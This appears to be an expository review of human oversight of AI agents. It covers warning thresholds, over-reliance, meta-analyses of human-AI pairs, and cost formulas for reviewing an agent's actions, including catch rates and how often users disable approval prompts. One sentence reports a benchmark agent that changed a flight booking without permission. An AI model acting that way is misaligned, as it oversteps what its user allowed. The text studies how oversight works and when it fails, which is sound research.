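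An agent can announce its intentions by showing what it is about to do, for example with a line on a screen marking a robot's planned path. Retzlaff and colleagues argue that predictable behaviour is a major part of trust, and that an announcement is simpler than an explanation because it gives no reasons. The high rejection rate for Claude Code's plans is some evidence that people engage with stated intentions. Each announcement takes some attention, and while a planned path is quick to read, a stream of spoken messages could distract an operator who is watching the ground. Retzlaff and colleagues suggest trying smartwatches, headphones and simple lights.

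In a start-up check, modeled on the warning lights a car briefly turns on, the operator looks over a short list of the most relevant readings and confirms that the robot is interpreting its surroundings correctly. Retzlaff and colleagues expect the check to benefit trust considerably but don't measure the effect. It should take little time and could reveal a dirty camera or the wrong map, but not a fault that develops an hour later. An operator who sees the same normal readings every morning may also stop reading them, as happens with approval prompts.

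Showing explanations only when users ask for them, and letting experienced users turn them off, limits the load on users. But a user who trusts the agent too much has little reason to ask. Evidence on whether explanations improve accuracy is mixed. The studies of agents before release showed that explanations can raise confidence without improving judgement. But *Implementation of Human-AI Interaction in Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which experts were about 5–8% more successful with an AI aid that highlighted the relevant parts of an image than with one that gave no explanation. Explanations must also arrive in time, since one that comes several seconds late is useless to someone who had to stop a moving vehicle.

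An uncertainty warning, such as a light that comes on when the agent is unsure, shows users when to pay attention. In principle, this lets them calibrate their trust, relying on the agent more when the light is off and less when it is on. Xiao and colleagues also describe an experimental system that monitored how people relied on it and showed an alert or explanation only when they seemed to trust it too much or too little. This helped bring their trust into line with its performance. Such a system interrupts users less than a constant display, but it needs a good estimate of its own reliability to detect when they misjudge it.

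### Setting the threshold for a warning

A warning light needs a threshold, the level of uncertainty at which it comes on. A lower threshold catches more failures but causes more needless alarms.

Suppose the forestry robot makes 1,000 route decisions a week, and 20 of them would leave it stuck. Freeing it takes 60 minutes. When the light comes on, the robot waits while the operator checks the route, which takes two minutes and always prevents the failure if there is one. The weekly cost in minutes is

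cost = 60 × missed failures + 2 × warnings

With invented figures for how well the robot's uncertainty predicts failure, the options compare as follows:

| Threshold | Failures caught | Failures missed | Needless alarms | Warnings that are real | Weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 0 | 20 | 0 | – | 1,200 minutes |
| High | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 640 minutes |
| Medium | 16 | 4 | 49 | 25% | 370 minutes |
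| Low | 19 | 1 | 196 | 9% | 490 minutes |

The medium threshold is best here, even though three out of four warnings are needless. If getting stuck wasted a whole day, or the robot could injure someone, the low threshold would be better.

This calculation assumes the operator checks every warning. With the low threshold, more than 90% of warnings are false alarms, and a tired operator might start to ignore half the warnings. About ten failures would then get through, and the total time lost would rise to 845 minutes, more than with the high threshold. Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and say these alarms often occur because designers set the threshold without considering how rare the problem is.

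Improving the robot makes this worse. Suppose an update reduces the failures from 20 a week to two, and the light still tells safe routes from dangerous ones as well as before. With the medium threshold, there are still about 50 needless alarms a week, and only 3% of warnings are real. The time lost is 127 minutes a week, compared with 120 with no warnings and 82 with the high threshold. A developer should therefore recalculate the threshold after every update.

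No threshold solves the problem of an agent that is confident but wrong. The light can stay off during dangers the robot has not learned, just as the HIGHLIGHTS summaries can miss them, and an operator who relies on it may look up too late. Before release, the team should count the failures that occur with the light off and tell operators in which conditions they happened.

### When more trust makes things worse

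Retzlaff and colleagues recommend building trust because people may not use a system they distrust. That makes sense if the agent is better than the alternative. Suppose instead that the forestry robot picks the right path only 60% of the time, while its operator is still right 70% of the time. If a friendlier display persuades the operator to accept every choice, they will get 60 forks out of 100 right rather than 70, although they would probably report more trust in a survey.

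*Algorithm Aversion* shows people abandoning a good model too soon, but they can also rely on a poor one for too long, so they do not reliably protect themselves from bad systems. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports that people may keep relying on automated advice after its reliability falls below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it. Xiao and colleagues cite a study in which merely labelling advice as AI-generated led people to follow it against the evidence and their own correct judgement.

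Trust can also rise for reasons unrelated to performance. Lee and See describe research in which people accepted software more readily when its manner resembled their own. Dominant users liked phrases such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive users preferred a more tentative tone.

Retzlaff and colleagues come close to the right standard when they criticise agents that fail to "gain (and deserve)" their users' trust. If an agent does not yet deserve trust, the developer should retrain it, restrict it to conditions where it works, or tell users how often it fails. Telling users may lower their trust, which would be an improvement with the 60% robot. A design change that makes users accept more of an agent's decisions helps only if it does not also make them accept too many of its errors.

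## Measuring whether the person improves the system

People can come to trust an agent more while the decisions they make with it get worse, so a team has to measure the quality of those decisions. It also needs the right comparison, because whether a person appears to help or harm can depend on the alternative.

### Four ways to do the same tasks

A full comparison has the same tasks done by the agent alone, by the person alone, by both together, and by the agent with an automated check in place of the person. Leaving one of these out can reverse the conclusion. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe a study in which people worked on different tasks with an AI system that was right 73% of the time. These are the shares of correct answers on two of the tasks:

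| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The person and the AI together did better than either alone only on the bird task. On the hotel reviews, the AI would have scored 73% if nobody had changed its answers, four percentage points more than the pair scored. A comparison with only the person alone would miss this loss, because by that measure the pair gained 14 points on the hotel task and 9 on the birds.

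Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, found the same kind of hidden loss in medicine. They reanalysed 8,723 judgements of chest X-rays and possible melanomas, made in six settings. Clinicians estimated the probability of disease, and estimates closer to the truth scored higher. (Saying 0.8 for a patient who has the disease scores 1 − 0.2² = 0.96.) In all six settings, clinicians with AI scored higher than clinicians alone but lower than the AI alone. With melanoma, for example, AI support raised the clinicians' average score by 0.084 but left it 0.021 below the AI's.

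Khosravi and Huo conclude that an organisation should keep a joint workflow only if it beats both the person and the agent working alone. By the same logic, it should also beat the agent with an automated check. In the Claude Code trial, for example, human review was better than no review but far worse than auto mode. For training, the automated alternative may be a learned controller like the one in *UniIntervene++*.

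Once an agent is in use, the organisation sees only the results of the workflow it chose. To find out what the agent would have done alone, it can replay some tasks in a copy of the environment. Khosravi and Huo estimate the person's contribution to each task as

gain = T − m − (R/q)(Y − m)

Here T is the result of the joint workflow, m is the predicted result of the agent working alone, and q is the probability of replaying the task. R is 1 if the team replays it and 0 if not, and Y is the agent's actual result in the replay. Suppose the person and agent complete a task (T = 1), m is 0.7, and the team replays one task in five. Without a replay, the estimated gain is 0.3. If a replay shows that the agent also succeeds alone, the estimate is 1 − 0.7 − 5 × 0.3 = −1.2. Over many such tasks, the average is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × (−1.2) = 0, which is correct because the person added nothing. A bad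 prediction makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

### What 106 experiments found

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combines the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed each of 370 results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If scores typically vary by 10 points, a g of −0.23 means that the pair scored 2.3 points lower.

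| Comparison | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

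On average, then, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. The apparent gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 results, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant.

The last two rows matter most to anyone deciding where to place a supervisor. In over 95% of the systems, the person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. The hotel review results fit this explanation, since people were barely better than chance and overruled good answers. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

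These results are a limited guide to supervising agents. The experiments mostly tested advice on single decisions, which is more like an approval prompt than a correction that changes how a robot learns. They leave out tasks that one partner can't attempt alone. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average doesn't predict well what will happen in any particular workplace. Picking the better partner after seeing both scores sets a slightly unfair standard, because one can score higher by luck.

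### Replies and newer studies

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. The typical participant did 30 trials in one session without finding out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback on the outcome. When people received explanations without feedback, the average effect against the better partner was −0.31. With both, it was +0.3, but that figure is based on only 24 results and its interval includes zero. None of the experiments varied only the feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the change. The objection is still serious for approval prompts, because a person who approves a harmful command may not hear about it for weeks, if at all.

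The original team has since repeated its analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier study. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better partner (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 171 results. The other 91% did not measure the AI alone, so they could not have shown a loss relative to the better partner. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some errors probably remain.

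Human-AI pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. As of 2024, only three experiments had assigned those parts in advance, too few to tell whether assigning them helped. The newer evidence is stronger but still comes from comparing different studies.

People may also do better when they can converse with the AI. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data on 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in dialogue with a language model. People alone were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o 71%, and the two together did better than either. Even Llama-3.1-8B, which scored only 39% alone, raised people's accuracy by about 16 percentage points. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve. In a second dataset, 1,621 people received advice with explanations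 but could not reply to it, and they did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. A prompt that offers only "allow" or "refuse" is closer to this one-way advice than to dialogue. Both models in the dialogues are old, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from supervising an agent.

Studies of agents have often found larger benefits. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) lists several in which web agents with human help outperformed fully autonomous ones. In *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025), 45 programmers solved 18.9% of coding tasks alone and 31.1% with a coding agent, while the agent alone solved 0.67%. Each problem appeared equally often with and without the agent, and nobody saw the same one twice. When a helper fixed only procedural failures and gave no advice about the solution, the agent solved 2.9%, so most of the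 benefit of pairing came from something other than fixing those failures.

However, the researchers kept only problems that the agents of mid-2025 nearly always failed. The result shows that people can help with such problems, but not how common those problems are. The paper notes that whether a task needs a person depends on the model, and later agents may solve some of these problems alone.

Other gains should persist as models improve, because they come from information that only the user has. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tasks with five levels of human involvement. In one task, a user wanted the cheapest economy flight but didn't mention the cabin. Working alone, the agent kept the booking in business class and changed it without permission. When the two worked as equals, the agent asked and got it right. When the user took the lead, the result was just as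 good but took 50% more turns. Across the benchmark, an equal partnership succeeded on up to 65.4% of the tasks that agents failed alone. Giving the human more authority than that brought smaller and sometimes negative returns. The human side followed preset personas, so real users may gain more or less.

*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) found that, in 1,482 simulated team sessions, adding collaborators could lower performance when nothing coordinated them. Performance improved when teams had a shared memory and a designated member approved selected actions.

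Better models have therefore not made the average human-AI pair better than its stronger member. The two meta-analyses cover different tasks and their intervals overlap, so the change from −0.23 to −0.35 doesn't show that pairs have become worse. But in the 2024 analysis, giving a human the final say did the most damage when the agent was better at the task than the person, and more workplaces will meet that condition as agents improve. A person who supplies missing facts or does a separate part of the work is better placed to improve the result than one who second-guesses a stronger agent.

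### A measure for each phase

| Phase | Measure | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Human minutes per unit of improvement, including time spent writing rewards and labelling | Treating human work as free |
| Training | Autonomous success rate, from test runs without help | Crediting the agent with the supervisor's rescues |
| Training | Intervention rate | Ignoring how much help a method needed to get its result |
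| Evaluation | Catch rate on planted errors | Taking a reviewer's confidence or activity as proof that they find faults |
| Deployment | False blocks | Praising a reviewer who catches everything by stopping everything |
| Deployment | Mental workload | Assuming that few interventions mean easy work |
| Deployment | Actual use, from logs | Assuming that people use a safeguard because it exists |

Several of these measures are useful in more than one phase, and most are misleading alone. An intervention rate shows how often a person stepped in, but not whether the help came at the right moments. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent could move through a maze itself or call on a person. Models that were good at the maze called on the person mostly when the person had the shorter route. A weaker model's requests did not follow this pattern, which its overall rate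 of asking would not show. The rate also depends on the threshold at which a system asks for help, so *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) recommends reporting the rate together with how the detector works.

Gains from human help should also be measured against a baseline without help. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, proposed "return on human effort", the average performance of a group of robots relative to the human effort they required. Suppose the plug arm succeeds 50% of the time after training without help, 60% after 10 minutes of help and 90% after 30 minutes. Return on effort is 6 points per minute for the 10-minute session and 3 for the 30-minute session, so the shorter session looks better. But the success rate rose by 1 point per minute over the first 10 minutes and by 1.5 points per minute over the next 20. A team that stopped early because of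 the ratio would miss the faster improvement. The team should also use real people for the final comparison, because Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the choice of simulated supervisor can change which training method looks best.

Planted errors are necessary because diligent people can miss faults without knowing it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw coding agents. They ran tests and inspected the output, but often failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although the share of defects they found varied a lot.

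Anthropic reports from usage logs that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off its approval prompts or told it to stop asking about shell commands. A catch rate measured with the prompts on doesn't apply to sessions run with those settings.

An evaluation also needs enough test runs. *UniIntervene++* ran 60 per task for each method. If a robot succeeds in 54 of 60, its true success rate could be from about 80% to 95%, so a five-point lead on a single task is weak evidence that one method is better.

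### What reviewing an agent's actions is worth

For a person who approves actions, a team can combine several of these measures into one estimate. Compared with no review, the value of reviewing N actions is

V = N[p·c·H − (1 − p)·f·B − t]

where p is the share of actions that are harmful, c the catch rate, H the harm avoided per catch, f the false-block rate, B the cost of a false block, and t the cost of reviewing one action.

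In a hypothetical example, an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 0.5% are harmful, and each harmful action takes 100 minutes of work to repair. The reviewer spends six seconds on each action and blocks 1% of the harmless ones, which wastes a minute each time. Review then takes 100 minutes of reading, plus about 10 minutes lost to false blocks. Repairing all five harmful actions would take 500 minutes, so each percentage point of catch rate saves 5 minutes. Review saves time overall only if the catch rate c exceeds 110 ÷ 5, or about 22%.

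At the 13.6% human catch rate from the Claude Code trial, the team would lose 42 minutes. This result is very sensitive to H, the time lost to a harmful action. If H were 10,000 minutes, a catch rate of just over 0.2% would be enough to avoid a loss.

Reviewing only high-stakes actions raises p. According to Vorwerck, an engineer at Nuro built a prototype that automatically approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. Suppose a similar filter picks out 100 of the 1,000 actions, including four of the five harmful ones. The table compares this with reviewing everything and with reviewing 1,000 actions that have already passed an automated check. That check has auto mode's catch rate of 89%, which lowers p from 0.5% to 0.055%.

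| What the person reviews | Catch rate needed | Value if c = 13.6% | Value if c = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 actions | 22% | −42 minutes | +90 minutes |
| 100 high-stakes actions | 2.7% | +43 minutes | +149 minutes |
| 1,000 actions that passed the check | Over 100% | −103 minutes | −88 minutes |

The same reviewer loses time in the first row and saves time in the second, even though the filter misses one harmful action. In the third row, even a perfect reviewer would lose time, because review takes twice as long as the 55 minutes of harm left to prevent. Without a check, a perfect reviewer would also lose time if the agent improved until fewer than about 1.1 actions in 1,000 were harmful. A team should therefore repeat the calculation whenever it updates the agent or the check.

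Reviewer fatigue also affects whether review saves time. Suppose the catch rate starts at 40% and falls by 0.05 percentage points with every prompt until it reaches 5%. After 360 prompts, it drops below the break-even rate of 22%, and review has saved a net 16 minutes. Every later review loses time on average, and after all 1,000 prompts the net loss is 24 minutes. A team that watched only the running total would continue until about the 720th prompt, when the 16 minutes have been lost again. It should stop, or let the reviewer rest, when the current catch rate falls to 22%.

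Few teams know c well enough to apply such a rule. If a reviewer catches 5 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could be from about 10% to 50%. Even catching 50 of 200 leaves a range of roughly 19% to 31%, which includes the 22% needed here. Planting hundreds of errors may also make reviewers more alert than usual. When the result is this close, reducing the number of prompts is easier than measuring the catch rate more precisely.

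### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses the average harm per catch, so it can fail to show that a reviewer stops small mistakes but misses disasters. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person may be worth including despite lower average accuracy if they prevent rare but extremely harmful errors. A team can calculate V separately for each size of harm, but a company that could not survive a single large loss should not convert that loss into minutes.

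c also changes over the years. The loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues warn of would lower it. But if developers use a catch to fix the agent, they prevent later harm that V does not include.

The formula also covers only the kinds of harm that someone thought to include. Mitchell and colleagues stress that nobody can list all of an agent's failures in advance, because developers build agents to work out for themselves how to do unfamiliar tasks. People sometimes notice faults that no test was designed to detect, as OpenAI's expert testers did with the April 2025 version of GPT-4o. Planted errors can't measure this ability, since somebody has to think of them first. A team can instead record every fault that only a person noticed, and how they noticed it. If hands-on testing revealed many of these faults and approval prompts revealed none, the record supports adding more testing rather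 than more prompts.

The formula has no term for accountability either. The Gusto engineer who checks production changes by hand told Vorwerck, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." An organisation may need someone who can explain a decision and answer for it. But a reviewer who has six seconds per command and misses most of the dangerous ones can take the blame for harm they had little chance to prevent.

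A decision can be accurate without being legitimate. Rejected job applicants may reasonably want a person with the authority to reconsider, even if the system makes fewer mistakes than a recruiter. Vaccaro and colleagues accept the person alone as a proper baseline where law or ethics rules out full automation. The employer can still test whether an automated check would help that person decide better.
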